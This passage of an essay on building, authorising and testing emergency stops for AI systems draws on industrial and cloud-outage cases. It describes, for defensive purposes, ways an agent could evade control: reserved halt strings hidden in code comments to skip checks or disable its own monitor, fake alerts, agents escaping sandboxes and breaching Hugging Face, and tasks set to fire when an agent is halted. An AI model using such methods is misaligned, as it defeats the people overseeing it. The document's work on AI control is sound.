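Workers may not pull the cord even when someone is there to answer it. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Liker told Graban that Ford had created team leaders to answer the cord, but that its finance department then warned it might eliminate the role unless the role proved valuable.

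A comparison of two plants at one moment is weak evidence, and the plants may have counted pulls differently. But Toyota is very unlikely to have had a thousand times as many problems. A laboratory whose staff never use the stop should likewise find out whether they had no reason to use it or feared the consequences.

The less work a stop halts, the more people should be allowed to order it, because some stops will be mistakes. If each of a laboratory's 2,000 employees ordered one mistaken stop every 20 years, there would be 100 a year. The laboratory could tolerate that if each stop halted one research job, but not if each halted everything.

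Everyone can have the authority to order a stop without holding a credential to carry it out. An employee could phone the person on duty, who holds the break-glass credentials and, as on an oil rig, has to carry out the order before questioning it. This answers another objection, that giving everyone a stop credential would make theft much easier.

### An authority table

A laboratory can put these rules on one page that staff read before they need it. The time limit and job titles in this example are only suggestions.

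| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one job | Any employee or contractor, alone | Whoever receives the order carries it out at once |
| Stop all jobs or cut the power | The duty officer, alone | Anyone on site may do it if neither the officer nor the deputy answers within two minutes |
| Let a job continue after a serious alert | The duty officer | The officer signs a written reason within 30 minutes, or the job stops |
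| Restart a job | The duty officer and someone outside the team that runs it | Both sign a statement of what caused the stop and why the danger has passed |
| Take over as duty officer | The next person on a schedule that names an officer and a deputy for every hour | The handover counts only when the new officer confirms it |
| Punish someone for a stop | Nobody, if the person acted in good faith | This applies even if there was no danger |

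One person can order a stop but two must agree to a restart, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some computing time, whereas a mistaken restart brings back the danger. A restart can also normally wait until a second person is available.

The second approval adds little if both people are likely to make the same mistake. Two colleagues who share a deadline and have read the same summary may well do that, so one of them should come from another team. The US offshore regulation requires only one person's approval, but that person must be on the facility and is responsible for everything that happens there.

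Some people would want someone outside the company to approve the end of a long pause. Infobae notes that OpenAI alone would decide when to end its September pause, and Menin argues that the AI industry should not regulate itself. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An outside reviewer might be practical for a decision like that, but hardly for restarting a single job that stops in the middle of the night.

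The officer needs a deputy because people sleep through calls. The two should use different phone networks, so that an outage like the one at Rogers cannot cut off both.

**Good faith** means that the person honestly believed there was a danger, even if there was none. A promise not to punish people who act in good faith does not protect an employee who halts another team's job to get its computers. The promise also has to cover indirect penalties, like the threat to Ford's team leaders. If a team has to pay for lost computing time out of its own budget, its members will hesitate to stop their own run. The laboratory could charge that cost to a company-wide account instead.

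Every use of the stop goes into a log, including accidental ones. Each entry should record the time, who used the stop, what they saw and what it halted. The third row of the table extends this to decisions not to stop. On September 20, it would have required someone to take responsibility in writing, by 10:35, for letting the run continue, and that person might well have preferred to stop it.

### Accidents, sabotage and text from strangers

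An accidental press is the easiest kind of misuse to prevent. A hinged cover over a button delays an operator by about a second. On a screen, the operator could type the last few characters of the job's identifier and see how many other jobs the stop would affect. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent more accidents, but it would bring back the delay that the table is meant to remove. The no-blame rule also helps, because someone who expects no punishment is more likely to report a mistake immediately.

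Sabotage is harder to deal with. A resentful employee, or an intruder with a stolen credential, could halt one job after another, and the two-person rule for restarts would make each halt last longer. Limiting the number of stops per person would be dangerous, because a real emergency may involve hundreds of jobs. It is safer to alert the duty officer after, say, three stops by one person within an hour. If the stops turn out to be malicious, the officer can suspend that person's credential, and everyone else can still use the emergency stop.

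Strangers may be able to trigger a stop without a credential if it responds to text that a model reads. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes reserved strings of characters that make Anthropic's Claude models end their response immediately. If a company uses such a model to check software for security flaws, someone could hide one of these strings in a code comment. The model would stop when it read the comment, and the remaining checks would never run. The record can look like a completed check unless the surrounding program treats the halt as an error.

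An attacker could use this to avoid an inspection or disrupt a service. Olejnik recommends removing the reserved strings before the model sees the text and separating outsiders' text from instructions. The company should also check each item separately, so that one halt cannot end the checks on a whole batch. If a check halts, the company should mark it as incomplete and repeat it by another method.

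This problem is most serious when the model that stops is a monitor. A monitor has to read what an agent writes, so an agent that learned of such a string could use it to switch off its own monitor. If a monitor halts, the jobs it watches should halt too or pass immediately to another monitor. Text that a model reads should never control the emergency stop itself.

Outsiders could also trick a monitor that is allowed to order stops. They might fill a web page with text that looks like evidence of an attack, so that every agent that visits the page sets off an alarm. A laboratory can limit the damage by letting the monitor halt only the job that set off the alarm and leaving wider stops to people.

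### When a stop is worth its cost

Staff also need to know how sure they have to be before they stop a job. They should stop it when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that stopping would avoid, and *C* is the cost of a false stop. Dividing *C* by *L* gives the lowest probability that justifies a stop.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, or $30,000 an hour. A false stop loses the hour of work done since the last saved copy, plus an hour for the review and half an hour for the restart, so *C* is $75,000. If the danger is real, the agent will do $2.5 million of damage an hour to other companies' systems for two hours before anyone else notices, so *L* is $5 million. A stop is therefore worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above 1.5 percent.

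If 5 percent of such alerts are real, stopping for all of them is clearly right, even though 95 out of 100 will be false alarms. The 100 stops cost $7.5 million and prevent $25 million of damage.

Staff can also investigate before they decide. Suppose they let the run continue for 30 minutes while they investigate, always reach the right answer, and stop the run only if the danger is real. In 95 percent of cases they lose nothing. In the other 5 percent, the agent costs them $1.25 million and the stop costs $75,000. The average cost is therefore about $66,000 per alert, slightly less than the $75,000 cost of stopping immediately. If the investigation takes an hour, the average rises to about $129,000. The two options cost the same when the investigation takes about 34 minutes.

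With these invented numbers, a 30-minute limit like OpenAI's is about right. But if the agent did damage ten times as fast, the break-even point would be less than three and a half minutes. A single limit for every kind of alert will therefore be too long for some. An agent breaking into another company's computers needs a much shorter limit than one writing bad summaries.

The cost of a false stop matters just as much. If stopping the run also took down a public service and cost $2 million, staff would need to be at least 40 percent sure of the danger before acting. They could act on much weaker evidence if the stop halted only the suspect job.

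The formula is least useful for the worst dangers. If many people could die, or an agent could permanently escape control, *L* is so large that even a tiny probability justifies a stop, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. For these cases, a laboratory should instead list the events that always require a stop.

The laboratory can do this arithmetic in advance for each type of alert, since staff should not have to do it at 3 am. It can then give them only the resulting instruction, such as "stop at once" or "stop after ten minutes unless the duty officer signs".

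## Halting in a safe state and starting again

Staff told to stop a system at once also need to know what state to leave it in. A halted agent might be halfway through a payment or have a script still running on another machine. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent has reached one depends on where somebody interrupted it and what they preserved. The designer has to define "stopped" in advance, because nobody will have time during an emergency.

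### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC's *BS EN 60204-1* (2018), the British edition of the electrical standard for machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a computer-controlled milling machine, which slows down before the power is cut to avoid damaging the cutting tool or the part it is making. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on.

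| Category | Machine example | AI equivalent | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fan that coasts to rest when its motor loses power | Cutting off the model's output at once | Yes |
| 1 | A milling machine that slows down, then loses power | Finishing or undoing the current action, then cutting off output | Yes |
| 2 | A robot arm that stops while its motors hold it up | Pausing the agent with its memory and permissions intact | Only as an exception |

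The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The exception covers machines that would become more dangerous without power, but something must then monitor the stopped machine and remove the power if it fails to stay stopped. By the same rule, a laboratory could use a pause as an emergency stop only if a separate device monitored the paused agent and cut it off if it produced any output.

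"Power" here means power to the moving parts. Under the 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard, releasing a clutch counts as removing power, even though the motor may still be turning. An emergency stop for an AI agent can likewise remove the agent's ability to act while leaving the computers on, as OpenAI's Control Room does.

Switching off the electricity is also a category 0 stop, but it can corrupt logs and slows recovery. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at one of its UK data centers on October 20, 2026. Power returned to the computer halls about 80 minutes after the batteries ran out. The storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed repair, so engineers did not start restoring traffic for almost another three and a half hours.

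### An agent halted between two databases

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record and then deletes the original. An operator orders a stop while the agent is working on record 4,217.

If an agent moving a customer's record between databases writes the new copy before deleting the old one, a power cut between the two steps leaves the record in both databases, and the customer might get two bills. If the agent deletes the old copy first, the record might exist only in the workload's memory, and a power cut would destroy it. The designer should therefore order the steps so that a halt can duplicate a record but never lose it.

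A category 1 stop would resolve the duplicate before the cut by deleting either the old record or the new copy. The stop can cut off the model at once while an ordinary program, with its own credentials, finishes or reverses the one incomplete move. The program should leave the 4,216 finished moves alone, since staff can reverse any wrong ones later.

Within one database, a transaction guarantees that either all of its changes happen or none do. Work that spans several systems usually needs compensating actions, one to reverse each step. *POLAR* (2026) traces the method to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem and describes its use for AI agents. One tool, SagaLLM, prepares these actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

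The cleanup program also needs a log to find the incomplete move. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records each of an agent's commands as "pending" before it runs and as "completed" afterwards. In the example, the log would show the copying of record 4,217 as completed and its deletion as pending. The old database might have deleted the record just before the cut, too late for the confirmation to get through, so the program has to check the database itself.

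If RAC cannot find a reversing action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is risky because an email tool that somebody forgot to list would count as harmless. Treating any unlisted tool as irreversible is safer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the irreversible ones.

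Reversal can be very fast if the designer has prepared for it. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's changes until a check is complete, and in 15 trials it discarded them in a median of about 4 milliseconds. Reversing changes that have already reached two databases would take longer. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, which suggests that few builders have prepared for reversal.

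The designer also has to decide who does the cleanup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns it to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the company using the agent, its platform supplier or both. If the two databases belong to different companies, those companies need to agree on who does the cleanup before the agent starts.

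### What must not delay the cut

A training run needs different preparation, mainly regular saved copies of the model. If the run saves one every 20 minutes, an abrupt halt loses 10 minutes of work on average. Each copy should go into a new file, so a halt during saving cannot ruin the previous copy. Staff can then halt the run immediately, without waiting for a final save, which may take minutes.

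The cut should not wait for the model to agree, a log to finish uploading or a database owner to approve. If the design allows time to complete an action, a timer outside the agent should start when the order arrives. When the time runs out, say after two seconds, the cut happens even if the action is incomplete. An agent that may be working against its operators should get no time, because the action in progress may be the harmful one.

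### What may survive the halt

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop what it has set in motion, as *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns. Staff should look for at least these:

- Jobs that the agent put in a queue may start after the agent has stopped. When power returned to Google's UK data center, cluster management began rescheduling jobs within 20 minutes, hours before engineers let traffic back in.
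- Scripts and helper agents may still be running, since they do not always stop with the program that started them.
- Requests for approval may still be open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires a stop to withdraw them all. Otherwise a colleague who clicks "approve" the next morning could set off an action that everyone thought had ended.
- Credentials may still be valid, and a script can use them without the model.
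- Copies of the agent may be running on other machines, under job identifiers that the stop order did not include.
- Notes in shared memory, changed settings and messages to other agents can influence programs that were never part of the halted job. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, *The Law of Stop* added the channel that agents use to communicate to its list of things an operator may need to cut.

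A halt can also start a new task, because an agent might have set up a program that runs the task when the agent stops sending a regular signal. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends disabling such a task before stopping the agent. That works for a planned shutdown, but in an emergency nobody may know that the task exists, and searching for it would delay the halt. It is probably better to cut off the agent's output, credentials and network access together, so that a task triggered by the halt can reach very little.

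Good records shorten the search for the agent's tasks. If a laboratory doesn't know which tasks belong to the agent, it may have to halt unrelated ones as well. Records don't help with a program that has reached a computer outside the laboratory's control.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025

Google had prepared a switch for one of its programs, but using the switch took half an hour, and the restart then caused a second problem. Ventrata reprinted Google's incident report for its own customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

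Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to the company's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's usage limits. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of limit check. It released the code region by region without trouble because the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. The code could not handle missing data, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag. The new check did come with a "red button" to turn it off.

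At about 10:45 am California time on June 12, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes of the first crashes and had found the cause within ten. The red button, a switch Google had built in advance, was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the crashes began, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. Three quarters of that time came after the diagnosis. Google did not explain why the switch needed another 15 minutes of preparation. An AI company that has written a stop but still has to configure it and send it to every region could face the same delay.

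Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Engineers limited how many could start at a time and sent some of the traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Some products that relied on Service Control took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted almost seven and a half hours.

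Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, a standard protection against this kind of overload. A program that uses it waits before trying again, doubles the wait after each failure and varies it at random, so that thousands of copies do not all try at the same moment. If 10,000 jobs each read a database once after a restart, spreading the reads evenly over five minutes instead of one second cuts the load from 10,000 requests a second to about 33.

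Google froze all changes to Service Control after the recovery. It also promised to make the program fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block customers' requests. A permission service like Control Room cannot use that fix, because failing open would let halted jobs continue. It needs protection against overload even more than Service Control does. If every engine requested permission at once when the service came back after a fault, the service could fail and halt all the research again.

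### An order for restarting

As on a factory machine, resetting the stop should not restart anything, so clearing a job's "stopped" mark should not put the job back in the queue. A laboratory could then restart in this order:

1. Save the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the workload's memory and the list of queued jobs to storage that the agent cannot change. They do this after the cut but before they kill any remaining processes, because killing a process destroys its unfinished work.
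2. Find the cause. ISO's 1996 standard has a simple version of this for machines with a long emergency rope. If the person resetting the stop cannot see the whole rope, the instructions should tell them to inspect the machine along its full length and find out why the stop was triggered.
3. Remove whatever survived the halt, and check any saved memory, settings or files that the restarted job will use.
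4. Get approval from the two people named in the authority table.
5. Restart a small share of the work, with new credentials and close monitoring, and wait before adding more.
6. Limit how many jobs can start at once, even after the small share has run well.

OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is an example of the second step. After pausing access, the company built tests from the model's failures and replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught many more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But a model may behave differently each time, so staff should repeat each replay many times, because one clean result is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

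The third step matters most when a job restarts from a saved copy, because the agent has no memory of what it did after the save. In *ACRFence* (2026), an agent restored to a point just before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, while an agent that was never restored did not repeat it in any of ten. Changing when the copy is saved does not solve this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that one order of saving and paying can lead the agent to pay twice, while the other can lead it to skip a payment it never made.

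In the database example, each move could carry a unique number, and the databases could skip any move whose number they had already processed. Single-use approvals need a similar check, so that an agent restored to an earlier point cannot reuse one. The restarted agent also needs an accurate account of what happened. The software in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reported to the model that a person had denied its request when a stop had closed the request, which could mislead the model about what it may do next.

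OpenAI restarted in small steps after the Hugging Face breach. It first restored a more limited way for workloads to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Facebook also brought its services back gradually in 2021 to avoid a surge in traffic.

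## Testing the stop

A stop that nobody has used since it was installed may have broken without anyone noticing. Even a stop that has worked many times can fail in a new situation, as Cloudflare's engineers discovered on December 5, 2025.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare inspects requests to its customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. That week, researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. To protect customers, Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a change that let its software examine the first megabyte of each request instead of the first 128 kilobytes (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing new rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off.

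Engineers at Cloudflare used a kill switch that the company had built to disable malfunctioning rules quickly. It had worked several times before, and they followed the written procedure. Most rules only block or record a request, but the testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule.

The switch disabled the rule correctly. A later step in the program then looked for the results of the second set of rules, found nothing because those rules had not run, and failed. The bug had been in the code for years.

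Cloudflare sent the order at 8:47 Universal Time through a system that updates all its servers within seconds, and the order had reached the whole network by 8:48. Alarms went off at 8:50, but engineers did not reverse the change until 9:11, and service returned a minute later. For those 25 minutes, nearly every request to the affected websites produced an error. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. They all used a standard set of rules with an older version of Cloudflare's software, and the newer version did not have the bug.

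In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer points out that a system meant to improve reliability had harmed the company. The switch's good record was evidence only about the types of rules engineers had used it on. Similarly, a laboratory that has stopped hundreds of evaluations has only weak evidence that it can stop a training run, or a job that uses several models at once. It should test the stop on at least one job of each type, on every version of the inference engine in use.

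The tests also have to cover the programs that depend on the halted job. Cloudflare's switch disabled the rule as the engineers intended, but code that expected a result from that rule then failed. A program waiting for a halted model's output could fail in the same way.

Undoing the order took far longer than sending it, partly because Cloudflare's security systems again kept staff from using their tools. A laboratory should therefore rehearse reversing a stop before testing it on anything important.

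### Starship's 40 seconds

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas for the first time. The rocket carried explosive charges to rupture its propellant tanks if it went off course, so that it would break up before it reached a populated area. It lost steering 85 seconds after liftoff and began to tumble. The onboard safety system sent the destruct command, and the detonators fired.

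The rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said breaking up the tanks would take more detonation cord, Foust reported in *Starship after the dust settles*. Musk also thought denser air lower in the atmosphere had probably helped to destroy the rocket, O'Callaghan reported in *Aerospace America*, so it is unclear how much the charges contributed.

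On the day of the launch, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relayed SpaceX's report that the system had "activated as intended", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023). The report was accurate in that the system had issued the command and the detonators had fired, but neither event meant that the rocket had broken up.

SpaceX had automated the decision partly to save time. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human operator takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. The delay at the last step was about ten times as long as the time saved. The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, so the delay hurt nobody. The FAA required a fix before the next flight, in November. SpaceX installed larger charges, and the system triggered again on that flight, according to OPB's *A ‘successful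 failure’* (2023).

A "stopped" message from an AI laboratory's stop service does not prove that the model has stopped, so a drill should measure the time from the stop command to the last output. One simple way is to run a harmless job in which a model sends a new number every second to a computer outside the cluster. The last number received shows when the output ended.

OpenAI counts Control Room's 35 seconds only from when the order arrives. If an operator first needs three minutes to find a laptop and log in, the total delay is more than six times as long. A drill should record when the operator decided to stop the system, when the stop service received the order, when it acknowledged the order and when the output ended.

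### How often to test

An expired password or a changed address can break a stop without anyone knowing. Frequent tests reveal such faults sooner.

Suppose the stop breaks silently at an average rate of *λ* times a year, and staff test it every *τ* years. If *λτ* is small, it is also roughly the chance that the stop breaks between two tests. The break is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

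*λτ* / 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this formula for safety equipment in chemical plants. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it by averaging the chance of a hidden fault over the whole interval. When faults occur at a constant rate, the exact average is

1 − (1 − e^(−*λτ*)) / (*λτ*)

The table gives both results for a stop that breaks once a year on average.

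| Time between tests | Simple formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One month | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Three months | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| One year | 50% | 37% |

"Once a year" is an assumption, and a laboratory should replace it with its own record of failed tests. Industrial parts can be much more reliable. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. The route to an AI stop probably breaks more often, because engineers keep changing the systems around it. Those changes also make the failure rate vary, so staff should test the stop after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

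Both formulas also hold only if each test finds every hidden fault and staff repair it at once. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the first condition "overly optimistic" for many plants, because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous.

HSE illustrates how much an incomplete test can miss with a valve that has an invented rate of 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If staff test the valve fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down, its average probability of failure is 3.2 percent. Adding a partial test every three months, in which the valve moves but does not close completely, lowers this to 1.5 percent because the test can find faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016. But even if staff repeated the partial test every hour, the probability would stay at about 1.4 percent, because the other faults could still go undetected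 for up to four years, until the next full test. A daily check that a stop service responds has the same limit if nobody ever uses the service to stop a job.

Repairs can add more risk than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the risk for two safety devices, either of which can protect the plant alone. If staff disconnect both for a month to repair one, the repairs contribute about 57 times as much to the probability of failure as hidden faults do. When a laboratory's main stop fails a drill, staff should keep the second stop in service while they repair the main one, and pause the riskiest jobs until they finish.

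### What a clean record proves

A stop that works in 30 drills in a row may still be fairly unreliable. If a stop fails in a fraction *p* of drills, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. So after 30 successes, a laboratory can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the laboratory would need 299 drills without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one a week. It could reach that number in a month by using the stop to end ten ordinary test jobs every day. But those results would apply only to the conditions tested, so 300 successes with the login system working would provide almost no evidence about how the stop performs when the login system fails.

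Old successes also lose value as equipment wears or software changes. Salem's neglected breakers worked two days before they failed together.

### A drill program

A laboratory can run simple checks often to find common faults, and run more realistic drills less often to find the rest. The frequencies below are suggestions.

| Drill | What staff do | How often | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
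| Component check | Test each password, key, phone number, address and battery, and send the stop service an order for a dummy job | Weekly | Which items failed, and how long each had been broken |
| Full stop of a small live job | Stop a harmless job that is producing output and using tools | Monthly, with a different type of job each time | The times of the decision, order, acknowledgement and last output, and anything that kept running |
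| Stop without the pipeline or login system | Repeat the full stop with both unavailable to the operator and to the stop | Every three months | Every step that failed or needed help, and every attempt to contact a blocked service |
| Unannounced night drill | Send a realistic alert to the operator on duty and let that person respond | Twice a year for each shift | The times of the alert, its acknowledgement, the decision and the last output, and whom the operator called |

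The component check should use the actual emergency equipment. An engineer who tests the stop from an office computer won't find out if the emergency laptop in the safe has a flat battery. Staff also have to put everything back afterwards, because a key left in the wrong position can disable a working stop.

Staff should sometimes test the full stop during a long answer, and at other times while the job has a script running or another job waiting in the queue, to see whether either survives. They should also leave the job halted long enough to see whether cluster administration restarts it.

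The drill without the pipeline or login system tests independence most directly. Staff can block the operator's equipment and the stop's own machines from reaching either system, while leaving both running for the rest of the company. The operator should start logged out, since an existing session may keep working after the login system has failed.

A drill that blocks only two familiar services can miss a dependency that nobody thought of. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had practiced losing whole data centers but had never practiced losing its backbone. In later drills, the laboratory should also block the network's naming service, the office chat and the cluster's control plane. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI planned to test its clusters by deliberately causing faults, and a laboratory could use its stop during similar tests.

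**The night drill** tests the operator's decision as well as the equipment. The operator should not know it is a drill, so the alert has to look real, but the job behind it should be harmless. Replaying an old incident is one way to produce a realistic alert. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face to its expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

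That result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack. A replay also tests only the monitors, because recorded agents cannot react to a stop. A laboratory can connect the replayed alert to a live but harmless job to test everything from the alert to the job's last output.

The laboratory can compare the result of the drill with its own rule. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit, an operator who takes 50 minutes to decide has failed the drill, even if the stop then works in 35 seconds. As with real stops, the laboratory should not punish the operator, because the usual remedy is a clearer instruction.

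Night drills may lead staff to mistake a real alert for another drill. The laboratory should tell staff that drills happen but never which alerts are drills, and require them to treat every alert as real.

The schedule in the table gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the stop again breaks once a year on average. Of these faults, 70 percent show up in the component check, 20 percent only in a full stop and 10 percent only when the login system and pipeline are unavailable. In an emergency that disables both of those systems, the average probability of failure is then about

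0.7 × (1/52) / 2 + 0.2 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × (1/4) / 2 = 2.8 percent

If the laboratory skips the drill that is run without the pipeline or login system, faults that only this drill can reveal will accumulate. After three years, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one such fault is present, no matter how many other drills have succeeded.

### When a test could cause an outage

Live tests can do damage. Cloudflare's engineers took down more than a quarter of the company's traffic when they turned off a tool they didn't need. A manager might reasonably ask whether the tests are worth the risk.

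The answer depends on what tests and emergencies cost. Suppose each full stop costs $3,000 in staff time and lost computing, and has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million. The average cost is $5,000 per test. Suppose also that a real emergency comes once every five years, and that a working stop would prevent $5 million of damage. Emergencies without a stop would then cost an average of $1 million a year. If the stop breaks once a year on average, the yearly cost of testing it every *τ* years is about

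$5,000 / *τ* + $1,000,000 × *τ* / 2

The total cost is lowest, at $100,000 a year, when *τ* is 0.1, or about one test every five weeks. Testing only once a year would cost about $373,000 by the exact formula, nearly all of it from emergencies in which the stop did not work. If tests were ten times as likely to cause an outage, the best interval would only roughly double, to about 11 weeks. With these invented numbers, the risk of an outage is a reason to test more carefully and somewhat less often, but not to give up testing.

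Careful testing starts with a dummy job on machines that nothing else uses. Staff can then test the stop on one server of each software version before trying it on shared equipment. Cloudflare's bug would have appeared on a single server running the old version. Testing in stages is also a better way to make a stop safe than sending out the order in stages during an emergency, when staff have no time to spare. Early tests should run in the daytime, with engineers ready to reverse them. If those go well, the laboratory can move on to night drills.

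Some parts of a stop are too costly or dangerous to test in normal operation. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, mentions canisters of fire-suppressing powder that a test would use up. SpaceX could not test its explosive charges on a flying rocket without losing the rocket. A laboratory can test its stop more easily, by cutting the power to a room during planned maintenance or just before it retires the machines. For a model that serves the public, it can move users from one data center to others and then halt the empty one. Neither test shows how customers' programs would react to a sudden halt, so the laboratory could also offer customers a test version of the service that stops without warning.

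It is harder to test a stop against an agent that is trying to avoid it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their restricted environments, to find out whether the restrictions hold. A laboratory could have models attack a copy of its stop in the same way, as long as the copy has no connection to the real one. If the attacks fail, that shows only that those models did not find a way past the stop in the time they had.

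### A checklist for an outside judge

Outsiders have little evidence for judging an AI laboratory's stop. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often staff have used Control Room to end a job or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Other companies have disclosed less. According to ZURB, a design company that publishes AI news, Guidelight AI Standards graded five laboratories on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its developer. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. These grades cover only published plans, so a laboratory could have a good stop that it has not described.

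Companies have a legal reason to say little publicly, since regulators could treat a specific promise they failed to keep as deceptive marketing. An assessor who can examine records in confidence will therefore probably learn more than one who relies on public statements. Safety cases would be a natural place for this evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that they cover operating practices and incident investigations as well as technical safeguards, although the company still regards full safety cases as a goal.

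| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Sign that independence exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A dated list of everything the operator needs, checked by walking through the steps | A diagram of the stop service that leaves out the operator's phone, login and network |
| Shared failures | The log of a stop made with the login system and pipeline blocked | The operator had logged in before the block began |
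| Effect | Output and traffic records from equipment that the stop does not control | The only proof is the stop service's own "stopped" message |
| Coverage | Results for each type of job and each engine version, and a list of engines without the check | Every drill stops the same demonstration job |
| Failures | Every failed drill, with its cause and the time taken to repair it | No failures at all, or drills postponed until a known fault was fixed |
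| Operators | The names and shifts of everyone who has used the stop in a drill | The engineer who built the stop carries out every drill |
| Authority | The time from alert to decision in drills and real incidents | A manager responsible for the halted project has to approve |
| Access | All accounts that can use or change the stop, including indirectly | The cluster's ordinary administrators can edit the stop |
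| Second stop | A test of each stop with the other disabled | Both stops use the same credential, program or network |

A perfect drill record deserves some suspicion. If a stop breaks once a year on average, 30 monthly drills will all succeed only about 8 percent of the time. A laboratory with that record may have an unusually reliable stop, or its drills may be too easy.

The most informative test is one that the judge chooses. The judge could arrive without warning, pick a job the laboratory can tolerate losing from the list of those running, and ask the operator on duty to stop it with the login system blocked. The laboratory can veto a job whose loss would endanger people, but if it vetoes every job on the list, its staff would probably hesitate to use the stop in an emergency too.
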